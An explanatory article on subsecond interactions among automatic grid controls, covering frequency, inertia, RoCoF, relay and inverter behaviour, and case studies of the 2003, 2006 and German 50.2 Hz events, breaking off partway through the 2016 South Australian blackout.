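# Subsecond interactions among automatic controls in power grids

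## How automatic controls keep a power grid running, and how fast they act

A power grid is a network of generators, transmission lines and customers that share one alternating voltage. Automatic controls run it from second to second. Some controls in substations disconnect equipment when a measurement passes a limit. Others adjust a power station's output or control the electronics that connect a solar plant, wind plant or battery to the grid. Most respond only to measurements at their own location, and many finish acting before anyone in a control room could notice that something had happened.

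These controls usually work very well. When lightning short-circuits a line, controls at its two ends disconnect it in less than a tenth of a second, and customers see at most a flicker. Occasionally, however, the separate responses of many controls turn an ordinary short circuit into a large loss of generation or demand. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. Its 2025 alert, *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling*, reports that more than 15,000 MW of generation has been unexpectedly lost in major events since 2016. That total is roughly the output of fifteen large nuclear reactors, though it was spread over many events, and the industry's planning studies had not predicted the losses. The alert concerns solar, wind and battery plants, but older machinery and, more recently, data centres have behaved similarly.

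### Frequency, voltage and reactive power

The current in a power grid reverses direction many times a second. Its frequency, the number of complete cycles per second, stays near 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and Australia and near 60 Hz in North America. Large rotating machines called synchronous generators, used in coal, gas, nuclear and hydroelectric stations, have traditionally set this frequency. Each has a heavy rotor that turns in step with the grid and with every other synchronous generator on it. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, depicts these machines as wheels joined by chains. The frequency therefore shows how fast all the rotors are spinning, and in normal conditions it is practically the same across the grid.

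Supply has to match demand at every moment because the wires store almost no energy. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official report on the North American blackout of 2003, states that electricity "must be produced the instant it is used". Batteries have become far cheaper since then, but they too must deliver power at the moment it is needed. If customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the difference comes from the kinetic energy of the spinning rotors, so they slow down and frequency falls. A surplus speeds them up. Large frequency deviations can make turbine blades vibrate and damage them, so power stations have relays that disconnect generators when frequency leaves a permitted range. Disconnecting a generator at low frequency protects the machine but worsens the power shortage.

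Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through the wires, varies from place to place, so it can sag in one city and stay normal two hundred kilometres away. Engineers usually state it "per unit", as a fraction of its nominal value, so 0.9 per unit means 90 per cent of nominal.

Voltage on a transmission network depends mostly on reactive power. Motors, transformers and power lines rely on electric and magnetic fields, which alternating current builds up and collapses in every cycle. The energy that flows back and forth in this process does no net work, but the wires still have to carry the current. Engineers call this flow reactive power and measure it in megavolt-amperes reactive (Mvar). Supplying reactive power at some point on the grid raises the voltage there, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Capacitor banks supply it. A synchronous generator can supply or absorb it,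 and its automatic voltage regulator adjusts the amount to hold a scheduled voltage.

Transmission lines also produce and consume reactive power. At light load a line is a net producer, and at heavy load it consumes a great deal. A grid that carries little power over many long lines therefore tends towards high voltage, and a heavily loaded one towards low voltage. Reactive power travels only a short distance on a heavily loaded network, as the Task Force explains, so a shortage has to be corrected in the area where it occurs. Otherwise, the voltage falls until it begins to collapse uncontrollably, and relays then disconnect customers or generators to prevent damage. Voltage that rises too high can break down insulation and cause arcs, so relays disconnect equipment in that case too, as they did on a very large scale in Spain in April 2025.

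### Inertia and the rate at which frequency falls

When a power station fails, how long the grid has before frequency reaches a dangerous level depends on inertia, the energy stored in the spinning machines. Inertia is measured in megawatt-seconds (MW·s), the energy one megawatt delivers in one second. A typical 1,000 MW generator stores about 4,000 MW·s, enough to sustain its full output for four seconds with the steam shut off. Denholm and colleagues give a range of two to seven seconds across types of plant. A machine contributes the same inertia at half load as at full load, as long as it is connected and spinning.

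The rate of change of frequency, or RoCoF, just after a loss follows from a short formula:

RoCoF = ΔP × f₀ / (2 × E)

Here ΔP is the lost power in megawatts, f₀ is the nominal frequency in hertz, and E is the stored energy in megawatt-seconds, which gives a result in hertz per second. The 2 appears because the energy of a spinning mass grows with the square of its speed, so a rotor that slows by 1 per cent loses about 2 per cent of its energy. When the rotors supply the missing power ΔP, they lose the fraction ΔP/E of their energy each second, and their speed falls by half that fraction.

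Suppose a 50 Hz system with 200,000 MW·s of stored energy loses 1,000 MW of supply. Frequency begins to fall at 1,000 × 50 / (2 × 200,000), or 0.125 Hz per second, and at that rate would take eight seconds to drop by 1 Hz. If the system has only 4,000 MW·s, the inertia of one large generator, the same loss makes frequency fall at 6.25 Hz per second, or 1 Hz in 0.16 seconds. A region that has just lost its link to its neighbours may have this little inertia, though a whole country never does. South Australia came close to this case in September 2016.

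The guide by Denholm and colleagues gives an intermediate example at 60 Hz. Thirty generators of 1,000 MW each serve 30,000 MW of demand, and one of them fails. The remaining 29 store about 115,000 MW·s of kinetic energy, and each rotor supplies 34 MW on top of what its turbine provides. Frequency falls at 0.26 Hz per second, which matches the formula, and reaches 59.5 Hz after about two seconds.

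The formula describes only the first moments, before anything responds. Many motors draw less power as they slow down, and a 1 per cent fall in frequency reduces demand by perhaps 1 to 2 per cent. In the thirty-generator example, frequency takes 2.2 seconds to fall to 59.5 Hz when the response of motors and other loads is included, rather than 1.8 seconds. The formula also gives an average over the whole system. In the first second after a disturbance, machines in different regions swing against one another, so a relay near the disturbance can measure a much faster change in frequency than the average.

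If frequency keeps falling, relays disconnect customers in blocks until demand again matches supply. This last defence, called load shedding, starts at 59.5 Hz in most of the United States, 59.3 Hz in Texas and 58.5 Hz in Quebec. Britain's 50 Hz system has nine stages, the first of which operates at 48.8 Hz and should disconnect 5 per cent of demand, according to *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?* (2019), an early commentary from the UK Energy Research Centre. The system's practical lower limit is 47.5 Hz.

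In the slower of the two worked cases, frequency falls at 0.125 Hz per second and takes almost ten seconds to drop from 50 Hz to the 48.8 Hz threshold, so power stations have time to raise their output. At 6.25 Hz per second, it reaches 48.8 Hz in 0.19 seconds and passes the 47.5 Hz threshold 0.21 seconds later. The relays that drop industrial loads in Texas act in less than half a second, which could still be too slow in the faster case.

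### The first second after a fault

A fault is a short circuit on the network. Lightning, a fallen tree or smoke from a fire lets current jump to the ground or between wires, and the voltage nearby collapses. The outcome depends on three kinds of equipment that respond quite differently.

A protection relay measures voltage, current or frequency and triggers a disconnection, called a trip, when the measurement passes a preset limit. On a high-voltage line, the relays at each end typically need about one cycle, 20 milliseconds at 50 Hz, to identify a surge of current as a fault on their own line. They then signal the circuit breakers, which need another cycle or two to open and interrupt the current. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance Guideline* (2018) describes a fault on a 500,000-volt line, caused by fires in California in 2016, that cleared in less than three cycles, or 50 milliseconds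 at 60 Hz. If a breaker sticks, a backup relay opens the surrounding breakers after a set delay, so the fault lasts longer and more equipment is disconnected.

Any choice of limit is a compromise between two kinds of failure. NERC's *2025 TADS DRI* (2025), the reporting instructions for its database of transmission outages, distinguishes failures of dependability, in which protection does not operate when it should, from failures of security, in which it operates when it should not. A more sensitive setting generally makes the first less likely and the second more likely. For a single line, it is sensible to err towards tripping, because an uncleared fault can destroy equipment and the grid can usually spare one line. That reasoning is weaker for ten thousand small devices with the same setting, because they could all trip at once.

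A synchronous generator near the fault responds physically before any controller acts. Its terminal voltage collapses, so it can deliver much less power to the grid, but the steam or water driving it does not change. The rotor therefore speeds up slightly and moves ahead of the other generators' rotors. Meanwhile, the generator feeds several times its rated current into the fault, which helps the relays detect it, and the voltage regulator begins to strengthen the magnetic field. When the breakers clear the fault, the rotor is still too far ahead, so the generator delivers extra power, which slows the rotor. The rotor swings back and forth for a few seconds and settles. If the fault lasts too long, the rotor advances so far that the generator falls out of step with the grid, and protection has to disconnect it.

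Solar plants and batteries have no such rotor. Like most modern wind plants, they are inverter-based resources, which connect to the grid through power electronics. An inverter switches transistors on and off thousands of times a second to shape direct current into an alternating wave. Most inverters on the grid are grid-following, as *Grid-Forming Inverter-Based Resource Research Landscape* (2024) notes, meaning that they track the grid voltage and inject current in step with it. A phase-locked loop does the tracking by continually estimating where the voltage is in its cycle and how fast it is moving through it.

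When the fault occurs, the inverter's current control reacts within about a millisecond. The inverter would have to inject more current to maintain its power at the lower voltage, but its transistors commonly tolerate no more than one and a half times their rated current, so the control holds the current at that limit. The phase-locked loop takes longer, some tens of milliseconds, because the voltage is low and distorted and its angle has jumped. During that time its readings may be badly wrong. Frequency is the rate at which the angle advances, so a sudden jump in angle looks like a brief rise or fall in frequency. A jump of 20 degrees, averaged over one 50 Hz cycle, registers as a change of 2.8 Hz, although no rotor has changed speed by nearly that much. *Momentary Cessation* (Guttromson and Behnke, 2020), a Sandia National Laboratories report on two Californian disturbances, lists inverters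 that tripped immediately because of such corrupted frequency measurements.

The inverter's next action depends on its settings. It may ride through, which means staying connected and behaving as required during and after the disturbance, ideally with a current that supports the voltage. It may trip, which opens a switch, and it then needs a reset that comes well after the grid has recovered from the fault. Or it may go into momentary cessation, in which it stays connected but the controller blocks the commands to the transistors, so the inverter injects no active or reactive current. It resumes automatically when the voltage returns to a set range.

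Momentary cessation during a 50-millisecond fault is sometimes harmless, but the resulting loss of power can be widespread and outlast the fault. Most of the affected Californian plants contained inverters that stopped injecting current whenever voltage left the range from 0.9 to 1.1 per unit, and a fault on a major line can push voltage below 0.9 over a very wide area. After the fault, an inverter may wait for a programmed delay and then raise its output along a ramp. Guttromson and Behnke found that in some plants a separate plant-level controller limited the ramp so tightly that full power returned only after two minutes. Losing that power for two minutes affects the rest of the grid much as a power station failure would.

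How a whole fleet of inverters behaved in the first tenth of a second of a disturbance was largely the result of a design decision made for small inverters on local distribution networks. Rules had long required those inverters to stop injecting current when voltage was abnormal, and NERC reports that manufacturers carried the practice over to large plants on the transmission system. Some limits did come from the hardware, such as power supplies and voltage sensors that cannot work at very low voltage.

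The strength of the local grid also matters. Engineers measure it with the short-circuit ratio, which is the grid's short-circuit strength at a connection point divided by the rating of the plant there. A 500 MW plant at a point with a short-circuit strength of 1,000 megavolt-amperes has a ratio of 2. At such a low ratio, the plant's output strongly affects the voltage that its own phase-locked loop tracks. Below a ratio of about 1.5 to 2, depending on the manufacturer and the network, the loop and the current control can start to oscillate. A grid-forming inverter avoids part of this difficulty because it sets and holds its own voltage, as a synchronous generator does, as long as its current stays within limits.

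Small generators on local networks often have loss-of-mains relays, which can also act within the first second. These relays disconnect a generator when it appears to have been cut off from the main grid, because a section of network that stays live on its own can endanger repair crews and damage equipment on reconnection. They detect the cut indirectly, from a high RoCoF or a sudden jump in voltage angle, known as vector shift, but a fault on a distant transmission line can also produce either. Relays of this type disconnected small generators across Britain in August 2019.

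### How fast each control acts

The times below are typical of large grids, and individual devices vary.

| Control | Typical time | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Inverter current control | About 1 millisecond | Corrects or caps the current that an inverter injects |
| Phase-locked loop | Tens of milliseconds | Finds the phase of the grid voltage again after a jump |
| Fault clearing | Under 100 milliseconds | Relays and breakers isolate a short circuit |
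| RoCoF relays and load shedding | Tenths of a second | Disconnect small generators or blocks of customers |
| Turbine governors | Seconds | Open valves to admit more steam, gas or water |
| Operators | Minutes | Reschedule power stations, switch lines, restore reserves |

Mechanical governors are the traditional remedy for a shortage of power. In the thirty-generator example, they begin to raise output after a little over half a second and stop the fall in frequency at about three seconds, just above 59.6 Hz. Denholm and colleagues put the rate of increase at 0.3 to 2 per cent of a plant's capacity per second, so a 100 MW unit adds no more than 2 MW in the first second of its response. Inertia mattered little to planners while it was abundant, because it gave the governors more time than they needed.

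Inverters can respond to a fall in frequency many times faster than a turbine, provided that they have power in reserve and are programmed to do so. They act fast enough to cut a solar plant's output within milliseconds, or to make up a shortfall from a battery before a steam valve has moved. Denholm and colleagues conclude that this fast response reduces the amount of inertia a grid needs. Texas had already covered part of its need by paying industrial customers to disconnect automatically when the frequency fell to 59.7 Hz.

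Operators respond last, long after the automatic controls. Under the North American policy in force in 2003, they had to return the system to a secure state as soon as practical after a failure, and within 30 minutes at most. That much time is acceptable only because a second rule, the N-1 criterion, requires a grid to be able to survive the loss of its most important single generator or line at all times. Operators influence the first second after a failure mostly in advance, by deciding which power stations run, how much power each line carries and how much reserve stands ready. Planners and owners choose the control settings. Once the failure occurs, the automatic controls operate without human help. If several large pieces of equipment disconnect together when the plan allowed for one, nobody can intervene until the outcome is largely settled.

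### Common-mode trips, cascades and control interactions

Controls can combine to make a disturbance worse in three ways. In a common-mode trip, many devices disconnect at once because they share a design or setting and are exposed to the same disturbance. In a cascade, each disconnection changes voltage, frequency or power flow enough to cause the next. In a control interaction, controllers sustain an oscillation by continuously responding to the effects of one another's output, which can happen without any disconnection.

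Shared settings are common enough to make common-mode trips a standing risk. At about a quarter of the plants covered by NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance Issues Public Report* (2023), inverters had a protection that trips them when the phase-locked loop loses step with the grid, and its threshold made unwanted trips more likely during faults that relays clear normally. A fault that disturbs the voltage angle over a wide area may trip every inverter with that threshold. Each one responds to the fault rather than to its neighbours, so it would have tripped even if it had been alone.

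In a cascade, one trip changes voltage, frequency or power flow on the grid, which causes other trips that would not otherwise have happened. For example, when voltage is high, a plant that has been absorbing reactive power may trip on overvoltage. Voltage then rises further because the plant is no longer absorbing reactive power, and a neighboring plant that had been just inside its own limit trips too. A similar chain can occur through frequency, when the loss of some generators causes others to trip, or through power flow, when one line opens and its load shifts to a parallel line that then overloads.

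In a control interaction, automatic controls continually affect one another. For example, two inverter plants at the end of a long, weak line each adjust their current in response to the voltage they measure, and each adjustment changes the voltage the other measures. If the corrections are too late or too strong, each swing causes another. The resulting oscillations range from less than 1 Hz to several thousand hertz.

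The first two categories have counterparts in official records. NERC has transmission companies code each automatic outage as single, common-mode or dependent. For example, if an aircraft brings down two circuits on the same route, the outages have a common cause rather than one causing the other. The classification of control interactions is less settled. *Suitable Classification of Power System Stability Phenomena*, by Lindner, Abele and colleagues at Germany's four transmission operators, argues that the recently proposed class of "converter-driven stability" is highly ambiguous and offers no solid basis for deciding how to simplify a model.

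Investigators need sufficiently fast recordings to tell the three apart after an event. Control-room systems usually collect a value every few seconds, which is enough to show that power was lost but far too slow to show why. Phasor measurement units, which stamp each reading with satellite time, commonly report 30 to 60 times a second. A unit that reports 30 times a second cannot properly represent an oscillation faster than 15 Hz and may display it as a slower one that did not occur. Fault recorders capture the voltage and current waves themselves at thousands of samples a second, but only for a short window around a disturbance.

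With good recordings, investigators can largely distinguish common-mode trips, cascades and control interactions by their timing. In a common-mode trip, devices disconnect at about the same point in the disturbance, and each device's log shows that the fault had already pushed the measurement past the limit. In a cascade, they disconnect one after another, and between disconnections the recordings show voltage, frequency or flow moving towards the next limit. A regular oscillation in the output of several plants while they are still connected suggests a control interaction but does not prove one, because a single badly tuned plant on a weak line can oscillate alone and make its neighbours' voltage oscillate too. Investigators check whether the oscillation changes when one plant disconnects or alters a setting.

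The RoCoF formula can help rule out a cascade in which one trip causes the next by lowering frequency. On the 200,000 MW·s system above, the loss of 1,000 MW lowers frequency by only 0.0025 Hz in the first 20 milliseconds. A second group of plants that trips within those 20 milliseconds cannot have been responding to the fall in system frequency, whatever its relays recorded. Voltage, however, can change within a cycle of a nearby disconnection, so trips a few milliseconds apart may be a common-mode event or a very fast cascade, and engineers need the device logs to tell which. They can also apply the recorded fault to a model of one plant, leave out the other disconnections and check whether the plant still trips. But the loss-of-synchronism protections in NERC's survey were absent from the standard simulations of the period and from most of the older detailed models, so those simulations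 could show a plant staying connected through a fault that had in fact disconnected it.

Only cascades and control interactions involve controls reacting to one another. A common-mode trip may be just as large and fast, but it is often simpler to fix, because changing the shared setting can be enough. Real events also mix these forms. A common-mode trip can remove so much generation that frequency falls and a cascade begins. The British power cut of 2019 had elements of both.

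Some events last longer than a second. The Task Force's account of the 2003 blackout noted that instability can develop in a few cycles or over minutes. The series of storm-related faults that led to the South Australian blackout occurred over more than a minute, and the Iberian grid showed unusual oscillations about half an hour before it collapsed. But each decisive step in these sequences, whether a relay reaching its limit or an inverter blocking its transistors, took a fraction of a second.

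## Early cascades and uniform trip settings, 2003 to 2015

Before 2016, engineers mostly chose protection settings one device at a time, following two rules of thumb. A relay should protect its own line or generator, even if the rest of the grid is temporarily worse off. A small generator on a local network should disconnect at the first sign of a disturbance. *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), a study by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, traces the second rule to the design of local networks, which companies had built for customers who only consumed power. Protection on such a network might fail to clear a fault in a section cut off from the main grid, so small generators needed loss-of-mains protection, and many used a simple frequency limit.

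By 2012 engineers had good evidence that both rules were dangerous when thousands of devices followed them at once.

### The North American blackout of 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand in eight US states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, problems built up over nearly four hours and then spread across the north-east in about seven minutes.

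The slow part mostly involved failing software and overgrown trees. From 12:15, bad input data disabled the program that MISO, the regional coordinator, used to estimate the state of its network. A generating unit in northern Ohio tripped at 13:31. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm system failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, the local utility, and stayed down until after the blackout. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's 345,000-volt lines touched trees and tripped, although none was carrying more than its emergency rating. Their power moved to parallel lines, and the 138,000-volt network began to fail under the load.

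Operators could still have relieved the crucial remaining line, Sammis-Star, by cutting off customers. The Task Force calculated that shedding 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron would have reduced the line's current from 120 to 101 per cent of its rating and raised voltage at the Star substation from 90.8 to 95.9 per cent of nominal. FirstEnergy had no relays to shed this load automatically, and its operators did not try to shed it manually. By about 15:46, when the companies involved began to realise the danger, it may already have been too late. Sammis-Star tripped at 16:05:57.

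Many of the important lines that tripped in the next five minutes had no fault on them. Their distance relays, the most common protection for transmission lines, had responded to heavy load as if it were a short circuit.

A distance relay divides the voltage at its end of the line by the current to get the apparent impedance. In a short circuit the voltage falls and the current rises, so the apparent impedance drops. It increases with the length of wire between the relay and the fault. The relay compares the apparent impedance with three limits, or zones. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80 per cent of the line and trips without delay. Zone 2 reaches slightly past the far end and trips after a short delay, which gives relays closer to the fault time to act. Zone 3 reaches well beyond the line and trips after a longer delay, as a backup in case the protection on a neighbouring line fails. Because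 zone 3 reaches so far, its limit is fairly high, and the apparent impedance of a line that is merely overloaded can fall below it.

Apparent power S is voltage times current, so the impedance V/I equals V²/S. In per unit, a line at nominal voltage and rated load has an apparent impedance of 1²/1, or 1.0. Suppose that the voltage sags to 0.85 and the load rises to 1.3:

Z = V² / S = 0.85² / 1.3 = 0.7225 / 1.3 ≈ 0.56

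The line is intact, but the relay measures little more than half the usual impedance. A zone 3 limit of 0.6, which would not trip the line on an ordinary day, would trip it now. The measured impedance depends on the square of the voltage because a load that takes the same power at a lower voltage needs more current. Relays also use the angle between voltage and current to help distinguish load from faults, but a large flow of reactive power makes this harder. The Task Force's figures for Star just before the trip, 0.908 for voltage and 1.2 for current, give an impedance of about 0.76.

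At first the grid settled after each trip. Trips became more frequent after 16:08:59, and from 16:10:36 they spread through western Ohio and Michigan in under three seconds. With those paths gone, power for eastern Michigan and northern Ohio surged around Lake Erie, from the mid-Atlantic states through New York and Ontario. Distance relays on the lines into New York responded to the surge as they would to a fault and tripped those lines too. The north-east was now an electrical island with too little generation, and it broke up into smaller islands. By 16:13 the grid had lost more than 508 generating units at 265 power stations.

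The Task Force concluded that zone 3 trips made the cascade faster and wider and left operators less time in which they might have contained it, but it did not blame the relays for starting the blackout. How much more time would have helped is uncertain, since FirstEnergy had already let most of an hour pass without disconnecting customers. When the Task Force reported, its simulations covered events only up to 16:10:40, so its explanation of what followed was a best hypothesis. It was more certain that relay settings for lines, generators and load shedding across the north-east were not coordinated to limit a cascade, "nor were they intended to do so".

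Its most urgent recommendation was to make reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties. NERC also wrote a standard that forbids the relays from tripping a line at 150 per cent of its rated current with voltage at 0.85 per unit. These values correspond to an impedance of 0.57, very close to the one in the example above.

### The European disturbance of 4 November 2006

Three years later, distance relays split the grid of continental Europe, and this time small generators made the resulting power shortage much worse. UCTE, which then coordinated the continent's transmission operators, called it the most severe disturbance in its history (UCTE 2006).

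The events that led to the disturbance of 4 November 2006 began when the German operator E.ON Netz agreed to switch off a double-circuit line so that the cruise ship *Norwegian Pearl* could travel down the river Ems to the sea. The shipyard then asked for an earlier time, and E.ON Netz told its neighbours of the change only three hours beforehand. According to UCTE's *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, E.ON Netz's staff judged from experience, without a calculation, that the grid could survive a further failure once the line was off.

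Power shifted to other lines, including one that linked E.ON Netz to its neighbour RWE. The relay at the E.ON end was set to trip at 3,000 amperes and the one at the RWE end at 2,100. E.ON Netz said its dispatchers had not known the lower figure. RWE replied that it had supplied its settings, most recently in 2003. It also mentioned them by telephone that evening. There had been a similar mismatch in Ohio, where FirstEnergy rated the Sammis-Star line at 1,310 megavolt-amperes while its neighbours assumed an emergency limit of 1,076.

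At 22:10:11 E.ON Netz connected two parts of a substation, expecting to reduce the current on the line by about 80 amperes. Later simulations showed that the current rose by 67 amperes instead. The line tripped two seconds after the connection, other lines overloaded and tripped, and the grid had separated into three areas before 22:10:29.

| Area | Balance after the split | Frequency | Generators that tripped |
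|---|---|---|---|
| West | 8,940 MW short | Fell to about 49 Hz | 10,909 MW, of which 4,892 MW was wind |
| North-east | More than 10,000 MW in surplus | Rose to about 51.4 Hz | About 6,200 MW of wind, which later reconnected |
| South-east | About 770 MW short | Fell to about 49.8 Hz | One unit of 210 MW |

Almost all large power stations in the west stayed connected, because their rules required them to operate between 47.5 and 51.5 Hz. Wind turbines and small combined-heat-and-power plants on local networks usually had to stay connected only down to 49.5 Hz, and many of them tripped. Relays and operators then shed about 17,000 MW of demand. The split itself accounted for only about 9,000 MW of this, and the rest, nearly half, made up for generators that had disconnected. More than 15 million households lost supply.

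The same tendency to trip helped in the north-east, where there was too much power. The loss of 6,200 MW of wind generation contributed most to the fall in frequency in the first seconds, and frequency soon settled near 50.3 Hz. But the turbines reconnected automatically within minutes, while the area still had a surplus, and frequency began to rise again at 22:13.

Most transmission operators had no live data on generating units connected to local networks. They instead ordered conventional plants to cut output, mainly in Poland and the Czech Republic, and wind power returning in northern Germany flowed east to replace it. One Czech line reached 140 per cent of its limit. UCTE considered a further split a real danger until operators reconnected the west and north-east at 22:47.

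Identical behaviour by small generators worsened the disturbance in one half of the continent and eased it in the other, within the same minute. A turbine's relay measures frequency at its own terminals, so it cannot detect how many other turbines are about to trip or return. The grid separated in a cascade, but the loss of wind power was closer to a common-mode trip, because the units shared narrow frequency limits and a large change in frequency exceeded them all.

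UCTE recommended that generators on local networks, including units already in service, meet the same frequency and voltage requirements as those on the transmission system.

### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

German rules introduced in 2005 and 2006 required every generator on the low-voltage network to switch off immediately when frequency reached 50.2 Hz. Michael Döring of Ecofys, a consultancy that helped to study the problem, noted that Germany had negligible solar power at the time. By 2012 it had about 31 GW, some 70 per cent of it on the low-voltage network. Döring estimated that up to 14 GW could disconnect at 50.2 Hz, and ENTSO-E later counted 14.5 GW before any retrofit.

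The continental grid kept enough reserve for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, roughly the output of two nuclear units that share one connection. Comparing that reserve with Germany's 14.5 GW of solar capacity overstates the danger somewhat, because panels across a country never all reach their rated output together. ENTSO-E assumed that at most 75 per cent of solar capacity produces at once, so Germany could have lost about 10,900 MW, more than three and a half times the reserve.

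Disconnecting generators is the right response to high frequency, as events in the north-east had shown in 2006. But a surplus of 2,000 MW could be enough to reach the threshold, and the inverters would then have removed several times that much generation, causing a large shortage.

ENTSO-E simulated this sequence on a day of low demand. Frequency starts at 50.1 Hz, slightly above normal, and the cable from France to Britain fails while exporting 2,000 MW. Frequency passes 50.2 Hz and 6,253 MW of small generators disconnect, the amount that would still trip at that level after retrofits in Germany and Italy. Frequency then falls through 49.8, 49.7 and 49.6 Hz within seconds, and more small generators disconnect at each step. Over 5,000 MW more disconnect at 49.5 Hz, and the fall stops only after heavy load shedding. ENTSO-E expected that without the retrofits, frequency would drop too fast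 for the first stage of load shedding to prevent a collapse.

None of this has happened, and ENTSO-E chose pessimistic assumptions where it lacked data. Frequency in Germany had reached 50.2 Hz during the Italian blackout of 2003 and again in 2006, but both events came at night, when solar panels produce nothing. VDE/FNN's *Nachrüstung von Solarstromanlagen zur Lösung der 50,2-Hz-Problematik geplant* (2011), a joint announcement by grid operators and the solar industry, pointed out that frequency had never reached that level in normal operation. Around midday on 4 May 2012, however, it settled at about 50.1 Hz without any disturbance, leaving a margin of only about 0.1 Hz.

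The remedy applied first to new plants, voluntarily from April 2011 and compulsorily from January 2012. FNN, the body that writes Germany's technical grid rules, set out three options for older plants in its *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011). Inverters with suitable software could adopt either of two newer standards and reduce their output gradually as frequency rose. Other inverters would still switch off abruptly, but at frequencies that differed by model. FNN expected about two-thirds of the retrofit to use this last option.

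Staggering works because many abrupt disconnections at different frequencies add up to a nearly smooth reduction in output. Suppose that 9 GW of inverters have thresholds spread evenly from 50.2 to 51.5 Hz, the range over which the newer inverters reduce their output. Each rise of 0.01 Hz then disconnects about 70 MW, whereas the same rise can disconnect all 9 GW if the inverters share a single threshold. The staggered inverters are no more sophisticated than before and do not communicate with one another.

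FNN's plan covered about 315,000 systems, all larger than 10 kilowatts and installed since September 2005, which excluded small rooftop systems on family homes. Electricians had to visit most of the inverters, at a rate of 8,500 to 11,000 a month. The estimated cost was €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €550 per system. By the time the government made the work compulsory in July 2012, Döring put the number of affected systems at about 400,000. Electricity customers paid for the work through grid charges and the renewable energy levy. Owners who refused to cooperate could lose the guaranteed price for their solar power.

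After the experience of 2006, ENTSO-E also recommended that small plants reconnect only once frequency had stayed between 49.9 and 50.1 Hz for one to five minutes, and then increase their output by no more than 20 per cent of maximum power per minute.

### Why the lesson did not spread

By 2012 it was clear that a setting that is harmless in one device can endanger a grid once manufacturers have copied it into a million. Neither defective equipment nor careless work explained the German case. VDE/FNN stressed that installers had always set the inverters according to the rules in force. Those rules dated from a time when small generators had little effect on the grid.

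Generators that would disconnect between 49 and 50 Hz, as many had in western Europe in 2006, were a larger part of the problem than those with the 50.2 Hz threshold. ENTSO-E's 2014 survey also counted these generators, which had 49,495 MW of installed capacity before retrofits, against a safe limit that ENTSO-E put at 3,000 MW. More than half of that capacity was in Germany, mostly wind, biomass and combined heat and power. The original German ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Technologie's *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes*, applied only to solar plants, and the government later extended it to the other types.

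One reason for the delay is that the old settings were meant to help generators detect when they had lost the main grid. A generator that tolerates a wider range of frequency may detect this more slowly. The companies that run local networks are responsible for safety on those networks, but a wider range mainly benefits the interconnected system. In 2014 engineers were still looking for better ways to detect a separation.

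Records were also poor. ENTSO-E had to ask national operators what settings their small generators used, and the operators had not checked all their answers with local network companies. The 2014 survey found capacity that earlier counts had missed.

Cost was another obstacle, because the retrofit would prevent an event that had never occurred. ENTSO-E argued that cost-benefit analysis was the wrong tool for such a risk, and compared the retrofit to fire stairs, which a building must have even if a fire is unlikely. This argument is strong for new plants but less persuasive for existing ones, because an electrician has to visit each of them.

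By the end of 2014 Germany and Italy had large retrofit programmes under way, but ENTSO-E calculated that 8,182 MW would still be set to disconnect at 50.2 Hz after they finished, above its limit of 6,000 MW. France, Belgium and the Czech Republic each had more than 1,000 MW. According to Swissgrid, the Swiss operator, the continental operators introduced an incentive that required those among them with non-compliant plants to buy extra reserve in proportion to the risk. The matter was still open in January 2022, when the draft of ENTSO-E's *System Defence Plan* (2022) included a chapter on the disconnection of such generators.

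Engineers in continental Europe also applied the lesson narrowly, to shared frequency thresholds. Meanwhile, many small generators in Britain kept sensitive loss-of-mains relays, and manufacturers were supplying large solar plants in North America with inverters set for momentary cessation. A 2009 oscillation involving wind turbines in Texas had a different mechanism, which staggered thresholds would not have addressed.

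## The South Australian blackout of September 2016

On 28 September 2016, the whole of South Australia lost power, affecting about 850,000 customers. By midnight, crews had restored 80 to 90 per cent of the load that the damaged network could still supply, but the last customers did not get power back until 11 October. The setting that mattered most appeared in no published rule, unlike Germany's 50.2 Hz limit, whose danger engineers could work out in advance. The grid's operator learned of the setting only after the blackout.

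The fullest account is *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the final report of the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid of eastern and south-eastern Australia. Its times are in eastern standard time, half an hour ahead of Adelaide.

### Six voltage dips and a lost interconnector

Just before the event, South Australia was using 1,826 MW. Wind farms supplied 883 MW, five gas-fired units supplied 330 MW, and the other 613 MW came from neighbouring Victoria. Most of the imported power came over the Heywood interconnector, a pair of alternating-current circuits. The rest came over a direct-current link called Murraylink, which cannot keep generators on its two sides in step. If Heywood opened, the five gas units would be the only synchronous generators left to slow a fall in the state's frequency. They stored about 3,000 MW·s, less than the single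 large generator described earlier.

Shortly after 16:16, a storm that included tornadoes with winds of 190 to 260 km/h began to short-circuit power lines. Two tornadoes struck almost simultaneously, about 170 km apart, and damaged three 275,000-volt circuits.

| Time | Fault | Voltage at Davenport, in the north |
|---|---|---|
| 16:16:46 | Local line in Adelaide, soon back in service | 85% of normal |
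| 16:17:33 | Brinkworth–Templers West line, lost | 60% |
| 16:17:59 | Davenport–Belalie line, soon back in service | 40% |
| 16:18:08 | Davenport–Belalie line again, lost | 40% |
| 16:18:13 | Davenport–Mt Lock line | 40% |
| 16:18:14 | Davenport–Mt Lock line re-energised with the fault still on it, lost | 40% |

Relays cleared each fault in 80 to 120 milliseconds, as designed. Five faults occurred but the voltage dipped six times, because an automatic control caused the last dip. Most faults on overhead lines disappear once the current stops, so a recloser switches the line back on after a moment. On the Davenport–Mt Lock line the damage was permanent, and the recloser reconnected the grid to the same short circuit.

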